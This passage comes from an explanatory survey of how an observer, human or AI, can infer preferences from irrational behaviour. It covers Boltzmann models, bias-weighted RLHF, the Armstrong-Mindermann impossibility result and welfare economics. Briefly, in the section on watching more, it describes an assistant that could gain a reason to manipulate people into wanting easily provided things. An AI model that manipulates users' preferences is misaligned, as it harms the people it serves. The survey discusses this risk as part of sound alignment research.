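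Better networks than those in the 2019 study would reduce the loss from approximate planning, but they would not make the study's assumptions more realistic. A person's biases in one task may not carry over to another, since someone who plans a familiar journey well may plan her pension badly.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) allows for habits without learning a planner from thousands of examples. The ordinary logit rule treats each choice as a separate draw, so if two routes are equally good, it gives a person a 50% chance of going left even after she has gone left five times in a row. Laidlaw and Dragan instead put a prior on the person's whole policy and update it as they observe her choices. In a simplified version, every probability of going left is equally likely at first. After five left turns, the predicted chance of a sixth is 6/7, or about 86%.

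The method predicted people's behaviour and helped a computer work with them as well as models that imitate large amounts of human data, while using far less of that data. These results don't show that it inferred people's preferences correctly, because someone who habitually turns left could be repeating a mistake or could prefer the route on the left.

### Adjusting the precision

A simpler remedy is to keep the logit rule and estimate its precision instead of assuming a standard value. Comparing is usually easier than demonstrating, so a single precision for both is likely to be wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated the precision separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop a robot. To do this, they first asked for feedback on tasks where they had told the person the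 rewards.

In their simulations, overestimating precision did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1 and has a precision of 1, so she picks A 73% of the time. In five choices, she has about a one in eight chance of picking B more often than A. Suppose she picks B three times and A twice, and an observer is deciding whether A or B is better by 1. With the correct precision, the observer puts the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favour of B. An observer who assumes a precision of 5 puts them at 148 to 1. One who assumes 0.2 puts them at only 1.2 to 1, and will be easier to correct.

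Fitting the precision also helped with some systematic biases. It improved the inferred rewards for people who were short-sighted or attended mainly to peaks, though a correct model of the bias often did much better. It did not help with optimism. An optimist's errors depend on which outcomes she values, so the precision that fits her behaviour in one task may not fit it in another.

The precision also affects which questions are worth asking. The observer learned most from demonstrations when the person's precision was high, and from comparisons when it was low. A very noisy person who can choose any route may well choose one that reveals little about her preferences, whereas a comparison can limit her to two informative options.

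In a study of seven people who were given rewards to pursue, fitting the precision improved inferences from demonstrations made with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference to inferences from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm chose what kind of feedback to request. Calibration is harder outside the laboratory, because researchers can't assign people their preferences.

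Precision can also vary within one kind of feedback. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed making it depend on the state, so that a person can be more reliable in some situations than in others. In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, went further and let it depend on the answer. They asked a language model how likely it was that a cognitive bias lay behind each human judgement, and called this probability D. They then set the precision to

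λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply the precision falls around it. If an answer looks biased, its precision is close to zero and it has little influence on the learned rewards.

Their larger test used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases, such as anchoring on the first number one hears. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four, trained a reward model on the simulated judgements, and used it to train a language model. The language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed precision of 1, and 67.6% after training with the varying precision.

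Other fixed precisions did no better, because under the logit rule they change the size of the reward gap but not its direction. If 75% of the labels favour the biased answer, the fitted reward for that answer is higher by ln 3 divided by the precision. If the two groups of labels have different precisions, the correct answer gets the higher reward only when its labels have more than three times the precision of the biased ones, because there are three times as many biased labels.

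This makes the method a way of weighting data rather than a model of how anyone chooses. If the reward gap is 1 and the two precisions are 0.9 and 0.1, the "probabilities" of choosing each answer are 71% and 47%, which add up to more than 100%. The results also depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. When questions have no agreed answer, the judge could misclassify an unusual preference as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer.

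### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) is a theoretical study of what an observer can infer while she is still learning what she likes, if the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

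One model assumes only that the person has vanishing regret, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what is best for her simply by recommending whatever she chose last. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these recommendations exceeds the person's own loss by at most 1. But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much better one option is than another. For example, a person who settles on thrillers might like them slightly more than comedies or far more.

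The other model assumes that the person follows the logit rule with her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true values fast enough. How often she makes mistakes then depends on the size of her preferences, so the observer can infer that size from the overall frequency of each choice. Suppose that thrillers are worth 2 more than comedies to her and her precision is 1. For the first 100 evenings she thinks the two are equally good and picks each half the time. After that, she picks thrillers 88% of the time. The overall frequencies imply a gap of 1.7 after 1,000 evenings and 1.96 after 10,000, because the early mistakes, though systematic, make up a shrinking share of the record.

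For this calculation, the observer needs to know the precision and choose a reference point, such as the sum of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove similar results for choices in sequence. It is not yet known whether an observer can always efficiently predict such a person's eventual choice probabilities. The guarantees also require the person to keep learning until she gets things right. If she gave up on comedies after one bad film, the observer would misjudge her taste for comedies as she did.

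### Estimating preferences and errors together

Instead of fixing a model of errors in advance, an observer can include several kinds of error and estimate them at the same time as the preferences. In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to three language models playing games about public goods, shared risks and a common resource. The preferences are weights on the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The probability of action a in state s is

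P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a | s) + ωp_one(a | s)] + ε/m

where m is the number of actions. The player makes a tremble with probability ε. Otherwise, she looks only one step ahead with probability ω and plans to the end of the game the rest of the time. Both p_full and p_one are logit probabilities with an added tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and a discount factor affects the longer plans. Fixing the total size of the preference weights makes it possible to estimate the precision.

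The researchers gave the language models 24 descriptions of what to value. They used 500 scenarios for each game and told the models exactly how a computer-controlled partner would behave. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than fitting only the errors while assuming the instructed preferences, or fitting only the preferences while assuming nearly perfect choice. A model fitted to choices in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect planning with the instructed preferences.

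Simple tests of preferences were less useful. When the language models had no instructions about what to value, their answers to one-off questions implied that they cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own, but their play implied that they hardly cared about it. The difference persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot explain all of it.

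The correlation between instructed and inferred preferences was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but the instructions are an imperfect measure of the models' actual preferences. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred weight on it of 0.99 in the game about shared risks and 0.42 in the game about a common resource. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the method may have inferred their preferences incorrectly. Abels and colleagues note that a small contribution to a public good could mean that a player cares little about others, discounts later benefits or does not plan far enough ahead. Their priors favour the explanation that relies least on errors, and they acknowledge that estimating everything together does not guarantee that preferences and mistakes can be uniquely separated.

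## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from irrationality

Abels and colleagues needed priors to choose between explanations that fitted the same choices equally well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that every observer needs assumptions of this kind. Even an observer who watched a person in every possible situation could not distinguish what she wants from her mistakes in pursuing it. Favouring simpler explanations in general does not solve the problem.

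### One policy, many people

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure, good or bad, by which she turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. We can make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict what she will do in any situation.

The naive hyperbolic discounter from the gym example has a policy of joining when she is outside the gym and going home without exercising once she is a member. All the pairs below produce this policy. The last column shows what an assistant who ignored delay would do for her if the rewards in that row were really hers.

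| Planner | Rewards | The assistant's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | Joining −1, exercising −16, later benefit 30 | Get her to join and exercise |
| Indifferent: joins and goes home whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Any plan will do |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for joining, 1 for going home from the gym, 0 for everything else | Let her join and go home |
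| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for joining, −1 for going home from the gym, 0 for everything else | Stop her from joining |
| Naive hyperbolic, but acts on the rewards with their signs reversed | Joining 1, exercising 16, later benefit −30 | Get her to join and go home |

The first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. The one-line proof uses the indifferent planner, which produces the observed policy from every reward function. The policy therefore rules out no reward functions. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that could produce the policy from some reward function remains possible.

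A cautious assistant cannot avoid the danger by picking a compromise. If we ignore delay, the rewards in the first row make joining and exercising worth 13, staying away worth 0, and joining and going home worth −1. The rewards in the last row make the same plans worth −13, 0 and 1. The table shows how much less each plan is worth than the best one.

| Plan | Loss under the first row | Loss under the last row |
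|---|---|---|
| Join and exercise | 0 | 14 |
| Stay away | 13 | 1 |
| Join and go home | 14 | 0 |

The two losses always add up to 14, so every plan risks a loss of at least 7. This is an instance of a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

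### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these pairs look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the policy by applying the planner to the rewards. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
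2. Anyone who has the policy can build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs with other short instructions. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is "ignore the rewards and follow this policy". For the greedy one, it is "give 1 for any action in the policy and 0 for the rest, then take the highest".
3. These three degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
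4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards, as in the last row of the table, leaves the policy unchanged and takes another short instruction. Every sensible pair therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps only for a "reasonable" programming language, which they define as one where the conversions add no more than some small length c. The results follow almost immediately from that definition, so they depend on whether c is small. It should be in ordinary languages, since finding the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, and the results would then fail. No agreed definition excludes such languages.

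How small c must be also matters, because a common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If reversing the signs took 20 bits, the sensible pair could start out about a million times as probable as its opposite. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, made a related complaint about an earlier draft, whose guarantee weakened exponentially as the constant grew. However, a prior that favoured the sensible pair for this reason would be right only by luck, because a language could just as easily describe people as minimising costs, and the sensible pair might then need the extra signs.

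The last part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that any pair we would find sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain a detailed account of human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to specify the size of every such effect. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and with the order in which someone hears the questions. A sensible pair would therefore include information that the policy does not contain, about whoever drew the line between error and preference. Nobody has found a simple way to draw that line, but this is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

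The main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour does specify her true goals and her true errors. The observer could still use that description to build an indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever goals it is given, and the result would be only slightly longer. Simplicity would no longer count against her true goals and errors, but it would not be enough to identify them.

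Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple when the measure also counts a program's running time, although two of them do so only if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. One could instead require the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs. But a mixture could still meet this requirement, such as a planner that is indifferent outside the gym and greedy inside it.

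### Why watching more does not help

Changing the environment does not help the observer here, although it can remove the ambiguity that potential shaping creates, because different rewards then predict different behaviour. If someone offered the woman at the gym a contract that forced her to exercise and she signed it, the indifferent planner would have a third entry, and the greedy pair would include a reward of 1 for signing. The reversed pair already predicts that she will sign, because it makes the same predictions as the sensible pair in every environment.

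A blog post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the probability of that theory relative to general relativity. This does no harm in physics, because both theories give the right predictions, but it can do great harm with preferences, because an assistant would act on them. A comment under the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Two observers could both predict everything she does and still disagree about what she wants. One might conclude that she would rather give up coffee but lacks the willpower. The other might conclude that she wants heroin and is making a mistake by avoiding it, since she would probably want more if she tried it.

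The assistant may even have caused some of the behaviour itself. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, either it informed her about something she wanted or it manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that gives even a little credence to the idea that such influence only informs people could have a reason to manipulate them into wanting things that are easy to provide.

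Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2015. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" goal inference problem because the observer has all the data, and argued that it was still unsolved.

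Christiano argued that a perfect model of a person's behaviour only allows a machine to imitate her. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't help identify mistakes, since an accurate model predicts those too. Christiano expected a full account of human mistakes to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. He accepted that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

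One way round the problem is to ask what the person would decide if she had more information and more time to think, which avoids having to model her mistakes. But this assumes that longer reflection would bring her decision closer to what she wants, rather than lead her to choose something else.

### Which assumptions would be enough

Observing a person cannot establish which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about these things normative assumptions, and they predict that any successful method of inferring preferences will contain some.

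The usual solution is to restrict the planner, but this requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. The logit rule gives the same choice probabilities if we reverse the signs of both the precision and the utilities. For example, a person with a precision of 1 who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 behaves exactly like a person with a precision of −1 who values tea at −2 and coffee at −1. Economists and computer scientists exclude the second person by requiring the precision to be at least zero, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but no choice data could confirm it.

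Weaker restrictions may not be enough. Assuming that people plan in the same way in similar tasks does not rule out someone whose rewards are the opposite of what her behaviour suggests and who always minimises them, so Shah and colleagues did not rely on this assumption alone.

Stronger restrictions can fail in particular cases. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people stop making mistakes about an option once they have experienced it, which makes it possible to identify a preference that matters for welfare. This seems right for an unfamiliar dish, but for heroin it would mean treating an addict's choices as her true preference.

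An observer who knows that a chess player wants to win can learn how she plans and then apply the same planner to tasks where her goals are unknown, but the observer's knowledge that she wants to win does not come from her moves. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a game of poker in which Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would normally show which she wants, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

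If we could observe how Alice's brain reaches a decision, we might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Such evidence goes beyond choice and can distinguish people whose policies are identical. But we would still need further assumptions to decide which signals in the brain represent desires and which represent beliefs, because the signals don't come labelled.

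Asking people makes it easier to separate preferences from irrationality than observing behaviour alone. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people first reported which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with incentives to report truthfully. They then chose between lotteries. When their choices violated an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the axiom. This suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, used a similar procedure for economic games and reached the opposite conclusion, that most departures from standard rationality in those games reflected preferences.

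The contrast shows that asking does not always produce the same answer. But statements and revisions are also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can include them in its policy like any other behaviour. To learn from them, the observer must assume that people know what they want and report it honestly, or that a second answer is better than the first. The second assumption is open to doubt. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about whether their choices between gambles were rational, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational.

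People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, as they partly did in the experiments about the café and the donut shop. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorems apply to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. A machine could learn these assumptions by studying how people judge each other. Relying on human judgements would still be a normative decision, and where cultures disagree, someone would have to decide whose judgements to use.

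All four replies therefore add a normative assumption, as the theory predicts. The theorems show that an observer needs some assumption of this kind, but they leave open the possibility that a weak and uncontroversial one is enough.

### Revealed mistakes

Economists had been discussing the same problem for a decade. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Köszegi and Rabin show that it arises even if people never make mistakes. Suppose someone always shares a prize with a partner when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and would be happier if she had never had the option. Offering her a choice between having the option and not having it does not reveal which is true, because refusing it could make her feel just as guilty. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that well-being depends on what people get and not on what else they could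 have had, but no choice can test that assumption.

Since every approach needs untestable assumptions, Köszegi and Rabin propose using mild ones to detect mistakes. They first assume something obvious about preferences, so that a person's bets reveal her beliefs. They then compare those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a general theory of mistakes that also explains her behaviour elsewhere.

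In their example, a coin has just come up heads three times. A person prefers a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, which gives up $2.50 on average. If she cares only about average winnings, she must think that the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails, she makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped. When she has seen no flips, she picks the bet with the higher total payout in each pair. This is the gambler's fallacy from the earlier berry example, and it explains her choices much more naturally than a taste for betting on a change of side.

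The method also works for beliefs about one's own behaviour. Köszegi and Rabin imagine offering someone a small bonus for either exercising or watching television, and letting her choose which. If she chooses exercise and then always watches television, she has lost money by misjudging what she would do. The woman at the gym would make this mistake, and the greedy pair could explain it only with a special reward for placing losing bets. If she sometimes exercised, the evidence would be less clear, because she might be using the bonus to motivate herself.

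Finding a mistake does not always show what the person wants. In an example that Köszegi and Rabin raise against their own method, a pregnant woman plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will keep to the plan, but during labour she asks for one. Her later choice is better for her if she had underestimated the pain, whereas her earlier choice is better if she lost her resolve. Köszegi and Rabin see this as an ordinary scientific problem, which researchers can solve by finding other situations in which the two theories make different predictions.

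Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that this will always work. He notes that if we allow "masochistic" decision processes, which select the worst option as the anti-greedy planner does, we can reverse the conclusions of any theory of welfare. Most economists would exclude such processes, but Bernheim argues that the problem extends to models they take seriously. One of these is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where a person multiplies the utility of everything after the present by β, and by a further δ for each period of delay.

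On one interpretation, someone with β = ½ and δ = 1 has true preferences that do not discount the future, but she is irrationally drawn to the present. On another, her true preferences halve the value of a benefit with every month of delay, but an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her give it too much weight. Both interpretations predict the same choices, but they differ on which choices are mistakes.

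| Decision | What she does | Drawn to the present | Anxious about the distant future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 6 now for 10 next month | Refuses, since 10 × ½ = 5 | A mistake, since the benefit is worth 10 | Correct, since it is worth 5 |
| Pay 4 now for 10 in two months | Accepts, since 10 × ½ = 5 | Correct, since the benefit is worth 10 | A mistake, since it is worth 2.5 |

Bernheim lists three more interpretations, including two selves who bargain with each other and a single rational self who dislikes temptation. No test based on choices can tell them apart, so the fact that the data have never contradicted one of them is no reason to prefer it to the others. Köszegi and Rabin's method is most convincing when the mistake concerns a fact, such as the odds of a coin landing heads, and much less convincing when the question is which of a person's conflicting wishes should count.

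### Welfare without a theory of error

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without true preferences by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. Option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Ancillary conditions are circumstances, such as the order of a list, that affect her choice but should not matter to someone choosing for her. When her choice between x and y depends on these conditions, the criterion does not rank the two options.

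In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, the criterion would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5.

The criterion can never rank options in a cycle. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A. A person offered all three could not choose B, because A was available, or C, because B was available, or A, because C was available. But she has to choose something, so such a cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes contradicting the person's choices.

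This criterion avoids the impossibility theorem because it does not divide the policy into a planner and rewards. Instead, it relies on its own normative assumption that people should get what they would choose. If the woman at the gym had the anti-greedy planner, following her choices would give her the worst option every time. More realistically, any mistake that a person makes every time would count as being in their interest. For example, the shopper with the false belief about painkillers would count as better off with her usual brand.

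The criterion also fails to rank the options in many of the cases where people most want a ranking. Before joining, the woman at the gym would commit herself to exercise, but once there she would rather go home. If the time of choice is an ancillary condition, neither plan ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to disregard some choices, such as those made when a person was confused or manipulated. But one analyst might discard the choice at the gym because temptation distorts it, and another might discard the earlier one because the effort was too far away to appreciate. Bernheim and Rangel say of such cases, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." They regard the ambiguity as an honest result, and an analyst who wants a clearer answer has to argue openly for disregarding a choice.

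### Whether there is anything to recover

So far, the difficulty has been finding a person's true preferences among many candidates. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether such preferences exist. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for error treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and then try to work out what that agent wants. But psychology offers no evidence of such an agent, and economists do not explain how it would form its preferences.

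The argument centres on Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", propose helping people to make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like Joe. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they do not, he may still feel inclined to take whichever is at the front, and doing so would break no rule of reasoning. So Joe's choice can depend on the display without being an error, and correcting his errors may not reveal a stable preference.

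The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can often tell what matters most to someone without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, that is evidence that he prefers the fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and his co-authors answer that regret can depend on context too. In front of the mirror, Joe thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. If he had reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. Asking him which of these moments represents his true self would not help if his answer also depended on where he was asked.

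*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the correction of preferences in another way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which can be understood as whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then ask which preferences would be coherent for Joe without assuming that some part of him already reasons perfectly. This answers the charge of bad psychology but leaves open which coherent preferences to attribute to him, because he could become coherent by always preferring fruit or by always preferring cake.

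The objection does not apply equally to all choices. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay too much for energy because they misread complicated tariffs are making a mistake, since the suppliers sell an identical product and everyone would rather pay less for it. Comparing prices therefore shows which choice is better. But an observer who attributes a single reward function to Joe based on his choices between cake and fruit might be inventing it.
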